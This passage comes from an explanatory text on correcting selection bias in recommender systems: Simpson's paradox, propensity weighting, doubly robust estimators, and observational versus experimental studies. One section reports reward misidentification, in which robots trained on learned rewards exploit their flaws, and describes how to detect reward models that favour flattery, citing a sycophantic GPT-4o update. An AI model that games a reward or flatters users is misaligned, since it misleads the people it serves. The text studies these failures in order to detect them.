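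A baseline's poor performance is reassuring only about the features it includes. If the analyst leaves out the time of day and the full model relies on it, the comparison will not reveal the problem.

### Two models that change places

An overall score can also hide which items a model handles well. In Simpson's paradox, a comparison reverses when groups are combined. *The Simpson's Paradox in the Offline Evaluation of Recommendation Systems* (Jadidinejad, Macdonald and Ounis, 2021) explains it with a study of two treatments for kidney stones. Treatment A worked more often than treatment B for small stones (93% against 87%) and for large ones (73% against 69%). Over all patients, however, A worked in 78% of cases and B in 83%, because doctors had given A mostly to people with large stones, which are harder to treat. Averaging the results as if both treatments had been used on the same mix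 of stones gives about 83% for A and 78% for B.

They then looked for similar reversals between recommenders. They used each item's number of ratings to estimate its exposure, separated the few most exposed items from the rest, and scored each model on both groups. The table shows two models on the Yahoo song ratings. A higher score means that the model ranked liked songs nearer the top. BPR learns to rank songs a user has chosen above other songs, while matrix factorisation learns to predict the ratings themselves.

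| Songs used in the test | Share of test ratings | BPR | Matrix factorisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 995 less exposed songs | 92% | 0.218 | 0.250 |
| 5 most exposed songs | 8% | 0.622 | 0.330 |
| All songs, ordinary test | 100% | 0.270 | 0.266 |
| Songs chosen at random | Separate test | 0.169 | 0.172 |

BPR wins the ordinary test because of five songs. Weighting the two groups by their share of the ratings puts matrix factorisation ahead, by 0.256 to 0.249. Matrix factorisation also wins the random test, though by a small margin. On MovieLens, the equivalent reversal depended on four films out of 3,449.

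This is a looser use of the term than in the kidney stone example, where one treatment was better for both kinds of stone. Here each model does better in one group, so the overall winner depends on how much weight those five songs get. The single score doesn't show this difference, which matters when choosing a model. A service that mostly plays hits might reasonably prefer BPR, while one that wants to introduce people to unfamiliar music should prefer matrix factorisation.

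Jadidinejad and colleagues checked whether weighting the groups this way helps in general. They ranked 104 models with and without the weights and compared each order with the one from a random-exposure test. When models were scored on each user's whole ranking, the weights raised agreement, on a scale from −1 to 1, from 0.62 to 0.71 on the Yahoo data and from 0.20 to 0.28 on Coat, a small dataset from a simulated shop where people rated some coats they had picked and some that researchers assigned at random. When models were scored on only the top ten songs on Yahoo, agreement hardly changed, at 0.69 without the weights and 0.70 with them.

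Dropping the most exposed items gave even better agreement over the whole ranking, at 0.72 on Yahoo and 0.51 on Coat. But for the top five songs on Yahoo, it reduced agreement from 0.60 to 0.41. No way of combining the groups worked best in every case, so it is safer to publish each group's score as well as the total.

The number of ratings is also an imperfect measure of exposure, since a song may have many ratings because people love it. Even if the same model performs better in both groups, the platform may have shown items to unrepresentative users within each group, which splitting the data by exposure can't reveal.

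### Effects on the past

A placebo outcome is one that the displayed item can't have influenced, such as what a person did before seeing it. If the usual analysis finds an "effect" on that outcome, the people who saw the item must have already differed from those who didn't.

For example, on Day 2 in the invented shop above, 2,300 visitors saw garden tools, 1,900 of them gardeners, and 7,700 saw the umbrella, 100 of them gardeners. Suppose that half of the gardeners and 5% of the other visitors had bought seeds the week before. Then 42% of the people who saw the tools had bought seeds, compared with 6% of those who saw the umbrella. The display can't have caused purchases from the previous week, so the gap shows that the log is confounded. On Day 0, when the shop showed items at random, both figures would have been about 14%.

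The same check can show whether an adjustment works. When the analyst compares gardeners with gardeners and other visitors with other visitors, the gap in past purchases disappears. If it had only shrunk, the analyst would still need to adjust for some other difference between the two audiences.

The Steam reviews from the first two hours of play, described above, are a real example of a placebo outcome because the review prompt appeared only later, yet they still became more positive.

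This test detects only confounders that also affect the placebo outcome. If the shop shows umbrellas on rainy days and people click on them because of the rain, last week's seed purchases will look the same whether or not visitors were shown umbrellas. The analyst should choose an outcome that responds to the suspected confounder, such as whether visitors had looked up the weather forecast before the page loaded.

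A model's estimate of how much people like an item shouldn't depend on the item's exposure in the training data. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) tests this by varying how often a small set of items appears in the training data, or which other items compete with them. If the model's inferred preferences for those items change substantially, it is susceptible to exposure bias. The test requires an experiment or simulation that varies exposure while people's tastes stay fixed, because otherwise a real change in taste could be mistaken for exposure bias.

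### Training against the model and looking at the result

The tests so far score a model on existing cases. But developers use a reward model to train another system, which may find ways to score well that were rare or absent in the data. One way to discover them is to optimise against the reward model on purpose and examine the outputs.

In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) did this with simulated robots. They wrote a true reward for each of three tasks and used it to decide which of two recorded attempts was better. They trained a reward model on 52,326 such comparisons per task, then trained one controller to maximise the learned reward and another to maximise the true one.

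| Task | Reward model's test accuracy | Success with learned reward | Success with true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

The learned reward gave higher scores to the failing controllers than to the successful ones, so the fault was in the reward model rather than the later training. In the feeding task, nearly every recorded attempt approached the mouth from the front, so moving the spoon further in that direction was almost always an improvement. The reward model gave even higher scores when the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the person's head. In the reaching task, the arm folded up and spun.

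In the reaching task, the true reward depended on the arm's distance from the target and the effort it used, but the reward model also received the angles and speeds of the joints. The robot performed worse as Tien and colleagues left in more of these irrelevant inputs. Held-out accuracy was consistently a poor predictor of the robot's performance. Some reward models with more than 99% accuracy still produced bad behaviour, and in some cases a more accurate model led to worse performance.

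Later evidence from language models suggests that this result extends beyond simulated robots. In 2025 experiments, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar found the same gap between familiar and reversed cases in text, but they did not train a language model against the flawed reward models. OpenAI may have trained on a flawed signal in its sycophantic GPT-4o update that year, but the update combined several changes, so it is weaker evidence than the robot experiments.

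Developers can run a version of this test that takes less compute before any such training. For each of a few hundred prompts, they generate 64 answers and find the one with the highest reward among the first 1, the first 4, the first 16 and all 64. People then compare these winners without seeing their scores. The highest reward can only stay level or rise as the number of answers grows. If people's approval levels off or falls while the reward keeps rising, the reward model gives higher scores for something people do not want. Reading the winning answers often suggests what it is, such as extra length or flattery.

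People should make at least some of these comparisons, because a language model that favours style over substance, as the judge in the 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues seemed to, could approve the answers that the test is meant to catch. The developers should also repeat the inspection during the real training, which can shift a model's answers much further than picking the best of 64 does and may produce behaviour that never appeared in the earlier test.

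The same inspection works for a recommender. The analyst lists the model's top ten items for each user in a random sample and compares the items' length, age and popularity with those of the whole catalogue. If a model trained on the fraction of each video that users watched recommends almost nothing longer than ten seconds, it may have learned that short videos are easy to finish. Showing those recommendations to a small group of users and asking whether they want more like them would help distinguish a real taste for short videos from a flaw in the measure.

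## Correcting selection with weights and predicted ratings

If a test shows that a model learned the selection, its developer can often correct the data instead of replacing them. One method gives more weight to the kinds of cases that are rarely recorded, and another fills in missing ratings with predictions. A doubly robust estimator combines the two. Each can recover the true approval of 50% in the film example, where the recorded ratings give 74%. But all three need information that the ratings alone don't contain, and how well they work depends mostly on its source.

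### Estimating an average from incomplete records

A case here is one user paired with one item, and N is the number of all such pairs. Let *e* be the quantity to average, such as a rating or a model's error in predicting it. Let *o* be 1 if the case is on record and 0 if it is blank, and let *p* be its propensity. The naive mean averages whatever is on record:

naive mean = Σ (o × e) / Σ o

Inverse propensity weighting divides each recorded value by its propensity, and then divides the total by the number of all cases:

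weighted estimate = (1/N) × Σ (o × e / p)

A case with a propensity of 0.1 enters the data one time in ten and then counts ten times, so on average it contributes *e*, as it would in a complete dataset. In the film example, the data contain 72 fans and 2 non-fans who liked the film. Each fan counts 1/0.9 times and each non-fan counts 1/0.1 times, which gives 80 + 20 = 100 likes among 200 people, or 50%.

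The estimate is correct on average but depends heavily on the ten non-fans. One more like among them would have raised it to 55%, while one more among the 90 fans would have raised it by about half a percentage point.

The weights also need not add up to the number of people. Suppose that an eleventh non-fan happens to see the film and dislikes it. The weights then add up to 210, and the formula puts approval at 50% and disapproval at 55%. The self-normalised form divides by the sum of the weights instead of N:

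self-normalised estimate = Σ (o × e / p) / Σ (o / p)

This gives 48% and 52%. According to Schnabel and colleagues, it often varies less from sample to sample than the plain form but has a small bias. If all the propensities are equal, it equals the naive mean.

The doubly robust estimator starts with a prediction *ê* for every case, including the blanks. It then uses the weighted records to correct the predictions:

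doubly robust estimate = (1/N) × Σ [ê + o × (e − ê) / p]

The table applies it to the film example. The correct predictions are 80% for fans and 20% for others, and the wrong ones are 74% for everyone. The correct propensities are 0.9 for fans and 0.1 for others, and the wrong ones are 0.5 for everyone.

| Predictions | Propensities | Weighted estimate | Doubly robust estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
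| Correct | Correct | 50% | 50% |
| Correct | Wrong | 74% | 50% |
| Wrong | Correct | 50% | 50% |
| Wrong | Wrong | 74% | 74% |

In the third row, the average prediction is 74%. The 90 fans gave 5.4 more likes than predicted, and the ten others gave 5.4 fewer. After weighting, these gaps become +6 and −54, which add up to −48 likes. Averaged over all 200 people, that is −24 percentage points, which lowers the estimate from 74% to 50%.

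Li, Zheng and Wu (2022), in *StableDR*, give a formula for the bias that explains the whole table. Apart from its sign, it is:

bias = (1/N) × Σ (p/p̂ − 1) × (e − ê)

Here p̂ is the estimated propensity. Each term multiplies the error in a propensity by the error in a prediction, so the bias is zero if all the propensities or all the predictions are correct. Good predictions also reduce the noise. If we hold everyone's opinion of the film fixed and vary only who happens to see it, the weighted estimate is typically off by 6.9 points, while the doubly robust estimate with correct predictions is typically off by 6.0.

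All these formulas work for training as well as testing. Suppose a developer trains a model to minimise squared error, and the model must give the same prediction for everybody. It will predict 74% with the naive mean and 50% with the weights.

### The study that brought weighting to recommenders

In 2016, Schnabel and colleagues applied inverse propensity weights, long used by survey statisticians, to recommender systems. They first tested the weights on the film table described earlier, where error estimates based only on the visible ratings had ranked two sets of predictions in the wrong order. The weighted estimates matched the true errors of 0.102 and 0.026 stars on average over 50 random choices of which ratings to hide. Individual estimates were rarely off by much more than 0.01 stars.

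For that test they used the propensities they had set themselves. They then estimated the propensities from smaller and smaller random samples of ratings, and the weighted estimates were never worse than the naive ones. Estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate results than the true ones. The film example shows how this can happen. If eleven of the hundred non-fans see the film, the propensity estimated from the data for non-fans is 0.11 instead of 0.10, and the weights again add up to 200.

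Schnabel and colleagues tested whether weighting helps with real ratings, which is the more important question. They used matrix factorisation, a common kind of model that describes each user and each item by a short list of numbers and predicts a rating from how well the two lists match. They trained it with and without weights on ratings that people had chosen to give, then tested it on ratings of random items. One dataset was Yahoo's song ratings. They collected the other, Coat, from 290 online workers, who each rated 24 coats they had looked at in the simulated shop and 16 random ones.

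| Test on random items | Squared error, no weights | Squared error, weights | Absolute error, no weights | Absolute error, weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yahoo songs | 1.891 | 0.989 | 1.154 | 0.810 |
| Coat | 1.202 | 1.093 | 0.920 | 0.860 |

Weighting cut the squared error by 48% on Yahoo and by 9% on Coat. It also beat a more complicated method that models the ratings together with why some are missing. The best previously published result for Yahoo had a squared error of 1.115 and an absolute error of 0.770. Weighting achieved a lower squared error but a slightly higher absolute error.

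### Where the propensities come from

A platform that randomises its displays can log the propensities, but when people choose what to rate, an analyst has to estimate them. Schnabel and colleagues used a different method for each dataset.

For Yahoo, they compared the chosen ratings with a random sample. The chance that a rating of *r* stars is on record is:

p(r) = share of recorded ratings with r stars × share of all cases on record / share of random ratings with r stars

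In the film example, 74% of recorded opinions are likes, half of all people have a recorded opinion, and a random sample would show that half of all people like the film. The propensity is therefore 0.74 × 0.5 / 0.5 = 0.74 for a like and 0.26 for a dislike. Weighting each opinion by the inverse of its propensity gives an approval of 50%, which was already known from the random sample. The method becomes useful when training a model, because the large set of chosen ratings can be used to learn which songs appeal to the same listeners, and the small random sample can be used to correct the overall level.

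In the Yahoo experiment, the random sample was 5% of the random test ratings, or about 2,700, and the researchers tested the model on the other 95%. The two sets didn't overlap, but the weighted model had information about random songs that the unweighted one lacked, which matters when interpreting the result.

For Coat, the propensities were estimated with logistic regression, a standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome. The model used a worker's gender, age group, location and interest in fashion, and a coat's type, colour, intended gender and whether the shop promoted it, to predict whether the worker had rated the coat. This method needs no random ratings, but it assumes that, once we know these features, a person's opinion of a coat has no further effect on whether they rate it. If an unrecorded cause affects both the opinion and the decision to rate, the estimated propensities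 will differ from the true ones, a problem that *PUID* (2026) describes as widespread in real recommenders.

*Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, 2019) tested how much the random sample contributed. The table shows results on Yahoo's random songs, where a ranking score of 1 means a perfect order.

| Training method | Random ratings used for propensities | Squared error | Ranking score |
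|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | None | 1.83 | 0.772 |
| Weights | None | 1.73 | 0.791 |
| Doubly robust | None | 1.85 | 0.788 |
| Weights | 5% of the test set | 1.02 | 0.794 |
| Doubly robust | 5% of the test set | 0.97 | 0.798 |

The large gain that Schnabel and colleagues reported appears again only with the random sample. Without it, weighting reduced the error by about 5% with the best of four ways to estimate the propensities, and two of the other three reduced it little or not at all.

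The ranking scores hardly depend on the random sample, and they improve only slightly with any correction. In Saito's data, ratings of songs that users chose average 2.89 stars and ratings of randomly selected songs average 1.82, a difference of 1.07. A model whose predictions are too high by that much on average has a mean squared error of at least 1.07² = 1.14, which is more than the whole gain from weighting. Much of the gain therefore probably comes from using the random sample to lower the predictions in general. That helps a service that displays predicted ratings, but not one that only ranks songs, because subtracting the same amount from every prediction leaves the order unchanged.

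Saito's own method does not use propensities. It trains the model on the chosen ratings while limiting how much the model's disagreement with a rival model can differ between recorded pairs and randomly drawn pairs, whose ratings are not used. Without any random ratings, it reached a squared error of 1.29 and a ranking score of 0.816, the best ranking score in the test.

### Propensities for clicks

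Clicks need a different formula because a missing click can mean that the person never saw the item. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, treat a click as the product of exposure and liking, as in the model of slots on a page. If an item has a 0.1 chance of exposure, each click counts as ten likes and minus nine dislikes. The ten likes stand for the person who clicked and nine others who would like the item but probably never saw it. Their missing clicks wrongly count as nine dislikes, and the minus nine cancels them.

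One method estimates an item's exposure from its popularity, by dividing its clicks by those of the most popular item and taking the square root. A song with 100 clicks, on a service whose biggest hit has 10,000, gets a propensity (estimated probability of exposure) of √0.01 = 0.1. This is easy to calculate but treats popularity as a result of exposure alone, so a song that has many clicks because people love it will get too high a propensity and too little weight.

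On Yahoo's random songs, the method ranked songs better than two older methods on almost every measure. In a simulation, it still beat training without weights when exposure was extremely uneven, but by a smaller margin, because the large weights made the estimates noisy.

### How weighting fails

As with slots on a page, underestimating a small propensity does more damage than overestimating it. In the film example, if an analyst uses a propensity of 0.05 for non-fans instead of 0.1, the weighted estimate rises from 50% to (80 + 40)/200 = 60%. With a propensity of 0.2, it falls to (80 + 10)/200 = 45%. Schnabel and colleagues derived a mathematical limit on the model's error, which suggests that overestimating small propensities can even help.

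Even correct propensities can be too small to be useful. If only one non-fan in a hundred sees the film, the estimate will usually be 40%, because no non-fan who sees it likes it, but it will be 90% if one does. The estimate averages 50% over many repetitions, but the analyst has only one dataset.

When a group has no chance of being recorded, the methods give different answers, and none of them is based on evidence about that group. If the platform shows the film only to fans, the plain weighted estimate is 40%, because it counts non-fans as people who don't like the film. The self-normalised estimate is 80%, because it leaves them out. The doubly robust estimate depends entirely on the model's predictions for them. Saito points out that Coat has this problem, since male workers didn't rate women's coats and female workers didn't rate men's. The 9% improvement on Coat is therefore real but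 not covered by the theory behind the weights.

Mistaken ratings also distort the weighted estimate. If a non-fan who disliked the film clicks "like" by mistake, the estimate rises by five points. Li, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback*, note that standard corrections assume every recorded rating is accurate. Their method also adjusts for two error rates: the share of likes recorded as dislikes and the share of dislikes recorded as likes. If these are 5% and 10%, a true approval of 50% appears as 0.95 × 50% + 0.10 × 50% = 52.5%, and an analyst who knows the rates can reverse the calculation. The method estimates the rates from the ratings themselves, assuming that the data include at least one case that is certain to be a like and one that is certain to be a dislike.

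### Clipping, calibration and steadier weights

The usual remedy for huge weights is clipping, which raises every propensity below a threshold M to M. In the film example, setting M to 0.2 reduces the non-fans' weight from 10 to 5. One additional like from a non-fan then moves the estimate by 2.5 percentage points instead of 5, but the estimate now averages 45%, so clipping has introduced a bias of five points.

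Whether clipping helps depends on the amount of data. With 200 users, it reduces the typical error, including both bias and noise, from 6.9 points to 6.2. With 20,000 users, it raises that error from 0.7 points to about 5. An analyst should therefore lower the threshold as the data grow.

Calibration corrects propensities that are wrong throughout their range. A propensity model is calibrated if its estimates match the observed shares, so that a fifth of the cases it gives a propensity of 0.2 are on record. Kweon and Yu (2024), in *Doubly Calibrated Estimator for Recommendation on Data Missing Not At Random*, explain that the classifiers used to estimate propensities tend to be overconfident, so some of their propensities are far too low. Clipping changes only the most extreme values, so the rest remain overconfident. To check calibration, they sort the cases into 15 bands by estimated propensity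 and compare the average propensity in each band with the share on record. They then train separate adjustments for different groups of users.

A calibrated propensity model can still fail to correct selection at all. In the film example, half of all people are on record, so a propensity of 0.5 for everyone is perfectly calibrated, but it weights everyone on record equally and so leaves the approval estimate at 74%. The analyst should check calibration separately for groups whose opinions might differ, such as fans and non-fans.

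In *StableDR*, Li and colleagues changed the doubly robust estimator so that no single case can dominate it. They use self-normalised weights and train the propensity model so that the weighted average of the predictions over the recorded cases equals their plain average over all cases. With correct predictions for the film, the plain average is 50%. The weighted average over the 90 fans and ten non-fans on record equals 50% only if each non-fan counts nine times as much as each fan, which is the correct ratio. So if the predictions are right, this constraint corrects the weights.

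### Propensities that depend on the item and the rating

Schnabel and colleagues gave every five-star rating on Yahoo the same propensity, whatever the song. Huang and colleagues (2024) let the propensity depend on both the item and the rating. In *The Unfairness of Multifactorial Bias in Recommendation*, Mansoury, Huang and colleagues (2026) confirm in four public datasets that high ratings are concentrated on popular items. A five-star rating of a hit may therefore be much more likely to be recorded than one of an obscure song.

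Estimating a separate propensity for each combination of song and rating takes far more random data. The Yahoo dataset has 1,000 songs and five possible ratings, which makes 5,000 propensities, but the 2,700 random ratings that Schnabel and colleagues set aside are fewer than three per song. An analyst would have to pool similar songs or assume a simple relation between popularity and rating.

Mansoury and colleagues avoid the problem by replacing each rating with its percentile among the ratings of the same item, so five stars count for less on a film that nearly everybody gives five stars. With six recommendation methods, this spread recommendations more evenly over the catalogue with little loss of accuracy. But it can hide real differences in quality, since a film may get nearly all fives because it is excellent.

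### Weights as a way to widen recommendations

A linear autoencoder is a simple recommender that learns how strongly each item predicts every other item, then scores new items for a user by adding up the predictions from the ones they already chose. It tends to recommend popular items. Onishi, Hayashi and Kamigaito (2025), in *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders*, multiply each item's score by one divided by its propensity, which takes no retraining. They calculate the propensity from the number of people who chose the item, with a formula that levels off near 1 for the most popular items:

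p = 1 / (1 + e^(−α − β × ln(count + 1)))

β sets how quickly the propensity rises with the count, and α is set so that p is 0.5 halfway between the least and most popular items on a logarithmic scale.

On a MovieLens dataset with about ten million records, the share of films that appeared in at least one user's top 100 rose from 21% to 71%, and the ranking score stayed at 0.42. Propensities from the square-root formula for popularity raised the share to 99% but lowered the ranking score to 0.31. Clipping them at 0.1 raised the score only to 0.34 and cut the share to 32%.

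These results are useful to a service that wants more variety, but they don't show that the weights removed the effects of selection. Onishi and colleagues tested on ordinary held-out data and chose β to widen the recommendations without losing accuracy on that data. Their propensities are closer to an adjustable setting than to an estimate of how likely each record was to appear in the data.

### Rankings seen only in part

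The same approach works for comparisons between items. Chen, Fuh and Tsai (2026), in *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings*, assume that a comparison enters the data only if a person considered both items. They estimate each item's chance of being considered from its features and multiply the two chances to get the pair's propensity. If two well-known wines have chances of 0.8 each, the pair's propensity is 0.64 and its weight is about 1.6. For two obscure wines with chances of 0.1 each, the propensity is 0.01 and the weight is 100, so noise from large weights is a bigger risk than with single ratings.

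Multiplying the chances assumes that considering one item doesn't affect the chance of considering the other, which is doubtful in a shop that displays similar wines side by side. In sales records from an online wine retailer, the method predicted purchases better than a benchmark based on popularity, especially for products the customer hadn't bought before. But a popularity benchmark is easy to beat, and the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the weights from the benefit of modelling each customer's taste.

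### Learning from another model's predictions

Distillation trains one model to imitate another's predictions. Some developers use it to make better use of a small set of random-exposure data. They train a teacher model on the random records, then use its predictions to guide a larger model trained on ordinary records. This method still requires random records, which are difficult to obtain.

Kang and colleagues do without them. Their 2025 method uses a teacher model trained on ordinary ratings and relies on it most for user-item pairs that resemble the recorded ones, where such a teacher is usually accurate. For other pairs, the new model learns from its own earlier predictions, after a filter removes the unreliable ones.

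They designed it this way after measuring where existing corrections help. They trained a classifier to estimate how likely each unrated pair was to get a rating, then compared prediction errors at different likelihoods. Compared with ordinary training, a doubly robust method was much more accurate on pairs that people seldom rate but much less accurate on pairs that they often rate. This explains why corrected models can do better on random items and worse on the ordinary test, as described above. The new method improved on both tests. However, a model that learns from its own predictions can still reinforce its mistakes if the filter misses them.

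### Whether the gains survive better baselines

A correction looks most impressive when the uncorrected model is poor. The *StableDR* paper, by Li and colleagues, applies the same corrections to three kinds of recommender, so we can check for this. The table shows results on Yahoo's random songs, with each rating reduced to "liked" or "not liked". SLIM is a linear model that predicts each item from other items, and NCF is a neural model.

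| Correction | Matrix factorisation: error | Ranking | SLIM: error | Ranking | Neural: error | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.250 | 0.637 | 0.213 | 0.719 | 0.322 | 0.650 |
| Weights | 0.219 | 0.630 | 0.205 | 0.729 | 0.178 | 0.655 |
| Doubly robust | 0.209 | 0.657 | 0.205 | 0.734 | 0.171 | 0.663 |
| StableDR | 0.209 | 0.662 | 0.208 | 0.747 | 0.166 | 0.676 |

A program that always predicted a 50% chance of liking would have a squared error of 0.25. Before correction, matrix factorisation did no better and the neural model did worse, so their large improvements came from a very poor starting point. SLIM had a lower error before correction, and it hardly changed afterwards.

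The choice of model mattered more for ranking than the correction did. Uncorrected SLIM scored 0.719, well above every corrected version of matrix factorisation. On Coat, replacing matrix factorisation with the neural model reduced the error from 0.243 to 0.205 without any correction, a larger gain than any correction of matrix factorisation achieved. The standard doubly robust method raised the neural model's error slightly, to 0.208, while StableDR lowered it to 0.190.

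Doubly robust training still improved the ranking of all three models on Yahoo, by 0.013 to 0.020, and StableDR improved it by 0.025 to 0.028. Saito found gains of about the same size in separate experiments. These gains are small but consistent, and a developer could reasonably expect similar ones. A developer who has no random ratings, or whose baseline already predicts the overall level of ratings correctly, is much less likely to cut squared error by nearly half.

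For a fair comparison, the uncorrected model should have the same information as the corrected one. If the correction uses 2,700 random ratings, one baseline should use them to shift all of the ordinary model's predictions by a constant, and another should continue training the ordinary model on them. The developer should also tune every model with equal care. Developers often choose settings by a propensity-weighted score on held-out data, but that score will favour the wrong settings if the propensities are wrong.

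### Choosing a method

1. Decide which cases the average should describe. If the model will only ever handle cases selected in the same way as its training data, leave the data uncorrected.

2. Count the records in each group that the model must serve. If a group has none, collect some at random or exclude it from the model's use. If it has only a few, treat any result for it as provisional.

3. Use the best propensities available. Logged display probabilities are best, followed by a comparison with a random sample. Propensities predicted from features are weaker, and those based on popularity alone are weaker still. If a few hundred random ratings are affordable, they are probably worth more than a more elaborate formula.

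4. Inspect the weights before training. They should add up to roughly the number of all cases, although wrong propensities can pass this check too. Then divide the square of their sum by the sum of their squares. This gives the number of equally weighted records that would be about as informative. For the film it is 200²/1,111, or 36, so the hundred ratings are worth about 36.

5. Start with the self-normalised estimate. Add predictions, in the doubly robust form, if a model predicts well in every group, including those with few records. If a handful of cases still dominate, try several clipping thresholds and report how much the answer changes. A conclusion that holds at only one threshold is not safe to act on.

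6. Compare the corrected model with well-tuned uncorrected ones on random ratings that played no part in estimating the propensities or choosing the settings. Measure both the size of the errors and the order of the items, then run the ordinary test as well. If the corrected model gains only in the overall level of its predictions, a constant shift will do the same job with less risk.

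## Handling selection whose cause was not recorded

Weights and predicted ratings correct for a cause of selection only if the data record it, and platforms often don't know why a person rated a film or switched off a feature. An analyst can still work out how wrong the answer might be, and can sometimes find variation that the unrecorded cause didn't affect.

### Two audiences with the same records

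In the film example, suppose again that all viewers who like the film rate it, but only half of those who dislike it do. Weighting fans and others back to equal size lowers approval among raters from 85% to 61%, but the true figure is 50%. The weights can't remove the remaining error because they change only how much each group counts, and approval among raters is too high within each group.

The ratings alone do not show the problem, because a second audience could leave exactly the same records if it liked the film more and its opinions had no effect on who rated it.

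| | First audience | Second audience |
|---|---|---|
| Fans who like the film | 80% | 89% |
| Others who like the film | 20% | 33% |
| Effect of liking the film on the chance of rating it | Doubles it | None |
| Ratings from fans | 72 likes, 9 dislikes | 72 likes, 9 dislikes |
| Ratings from others | 2 likes, 4 dislikes | 2 likes, 4 dislikes |
| Weighted estimate | 61% | 61% |
| True approval | 50% | 61% |

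Any test on these records must give the same result for both audiences, although the estimate is right for one and 11 points too high for the other.

The same difficulty arises when a company uses an old log to estimate how well a new recommender would do. Jeunen and London derived the error of the weighted estimate when the analyst lacks a feature that the old system used. For a new system that would always show the same item, it is:

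error = average over all records of [o × r × (1/p̂ − 1/p)]

Here o is 1 if the old system showed that item and 0 otherwise, and r is 1 if the person liked it. The true chance that this person would see the item is p, and p̂ is the analyst's estimate of p. The analyst can't calculate the error because p depends on the missing feature.

In the earlier example, one item pleases only a minority and the other pleases 70% of everybody. Suppose the minority is 400 of 1,000 visitors, and the old system shows people the item that suits them better 90% of the time. The minority's item appears 420 times and pleases 360 people, so the weighted estimate of its approval is 86%, but approval would be 40% if everybody saw it. Self-normalising the weights doesn't correct the error, because their average is already correct. With these numbers, the estimates rank the two items correctly only if the old system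 showed people the less suitable item more than about 22% of the time.

### Four comparisons on Twitter

To measure how large such errors are in practice, researchers need cases where someone also ran an experiment. Milli, Belli and Hardt (2022), in *Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms*, studied four such cases at Twitter, each with millions of users. Twitter withheld a feature from a randomly chosen control group and gave it by default to a second random group. Between 1% and 10% of the second group switched it off.

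The random split gave the true effect on people who kept the feature. For the observational estimates, the researchers ignored the control group and compared people who had kept the feature with people who had switched it off, as an analyst without an experiment would have to do.

| Feature | Outcome | Observational estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised push notifications | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong direction |
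| Personalised emails | Minutes on Twitter | Wrong direction |
| Personalised timeline | Minutes on the timeline | Wrong direction |
| Filter for low-quality notifications | Number of strangers blocked | Right direction, 2.5 to 5 times too large |

They tried four methods. The simplest took the difference between the two groups' averages. Exact matching compared people who were alike on three yes-or-no features, such as whether they had a profile picture. Regression predicted what people who kept the feature would have done without it, and inverse propensity weighting weighted people so that the groups resembled each other. The last two methods used twelve features, including the account's age and how many tweets and followers it had. All four did poorly in every case, implying that personalisation made people spend less time on Twitter when the experiments showed that it made them spend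 more.

The weighted comparison would have looked sound to an analyst without the experiment. After weighting, the two groups differed by less than 0.1 standard deviations on almost every recorded feature, which is the usual standard for a good match. The remaining difference must lie largely in something those features don't capture. People who switch features off may be heavy users who know the settings well, or they may be the few who enjoy Twitter more without personalisation, in which case the setting works as intended. Milli and colleagues could not tell which, and concluded that studies of this kind are a poor alternative to experiments.

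### Whether causal estimates require predicting people

In an earlier abstract, Milli and colleagues drew a broader conclusion, which they called a "Catch-22". Platforms give people control because no model predicts their behaviour adequately, but estimating cause and effect from observational data requires such a model.

Horta Ribeiro (2022), in *Comments on "Causal Inference Struggles with Agency on Online Platforms"*, replied that this confuses causal inference with prediction. In a small simulation, one recorded characteristic influenced both who got a treatment and their outcomes. Horta Ribeiro added more and more noise to the choice of treatment, until the characteristic predicted that choice only slightly better than guessing. A regression that included the characteristic still recovered the treatment's true effect.

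The reply is right about prediction, since experiments work because nobody can predict a coin toss. But the simulation's only common cause is recorded, so the simulation doesn't address unrecorded common causes, which Twitter's data probably had. The 2022 version of the paper claims more narrowly that the analyst must account for every factor that influences both the choice and the outcome, and the reply's objection doesn't refute that claim.

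Horta Ribeiro also offered a practical explanation for the Twitter results. People have to visit the site to switch a feature off, so active users have more chances to do it, and three of the four outcomes measured activity. The proposed remedy is to split each such person's history at the point when they switched the feature off, then match them with someone who kept it and had been equally active before then.

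Milli and colleagues used features that mostly covered an account's whole lifetime, because people who never switched off have no date from which to count back. Matching could supply one by assigning them the date when the other member of their pair switched off. This would probably help, but Horta Ribeiro did not try it on Twitter's data. It also wouldn't account for a reason that arose at the moment of switching off, such as a new job that required more time on Twitter.

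### A Windows feature that some people switched on

Results from Microsoft are more encouraging, at least for one outcome. *Reevaluating Causal Estimation Methods with Data from a Product Release* (Young and Dillon, 2026) studied a new Windows feature during two weeks of December 2022. Microsoft switched it on for a random 2.6% of about 435,000 devices. In a separate sample of about 445,000, users had chosen the feature on 4.5% of devices. Those devices were in use for an average of 54 hours over the two weeks, compared with 38 hours for the rest of that sample.

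A general measure of performance was 1.21 higher on devices with the feature when users chose it, but only 0.43 higher when Microsoft assigned it at random. Young and Dillon removed the effect of selection on this measure by making several careful choices:

- **Trimming.** They dropped devices that had almost no chance of having the feature, judging by their recorded characteristics. This removed 32% of the sample, so the answer describes only the devices that remained. Without trimming, the margins of error of four of the five methods they tried missed the experimental estimate.
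- **Tuning.** They used flexible models, mainly ensembles of decision trees, and chose the settings by how well each model predicted cases outside its training data. With badly chosen settings, a doubly robust estimate could be as biased as the raw comparison. One model with default settings put the effect at −55, for a measure that averages about 4.
- **Averaging.** They combined 50 runs of each model, because the random way of splitting the data changed the answer slightly from run to run.

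With all of these in place, all five methods agreed with the experiment within their margins of error. Even plain linear regression did.

The second outcome was the one the feature was meant to change. In the experiment, the feature lowered its probability by 43 percentage points. In the sample where users chose, every method gave a much larger fall. The best estimate was 54 points, hardly different from the raw comparison. The devices, users and methods were the same as before, so a missing common cause is the most likely explanation. The recorded characteristics also barely predicted this outcome among devices with the feature. Given one device with the outcome and one without, a model based on these characteristics correctly picked the one with the outcome 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

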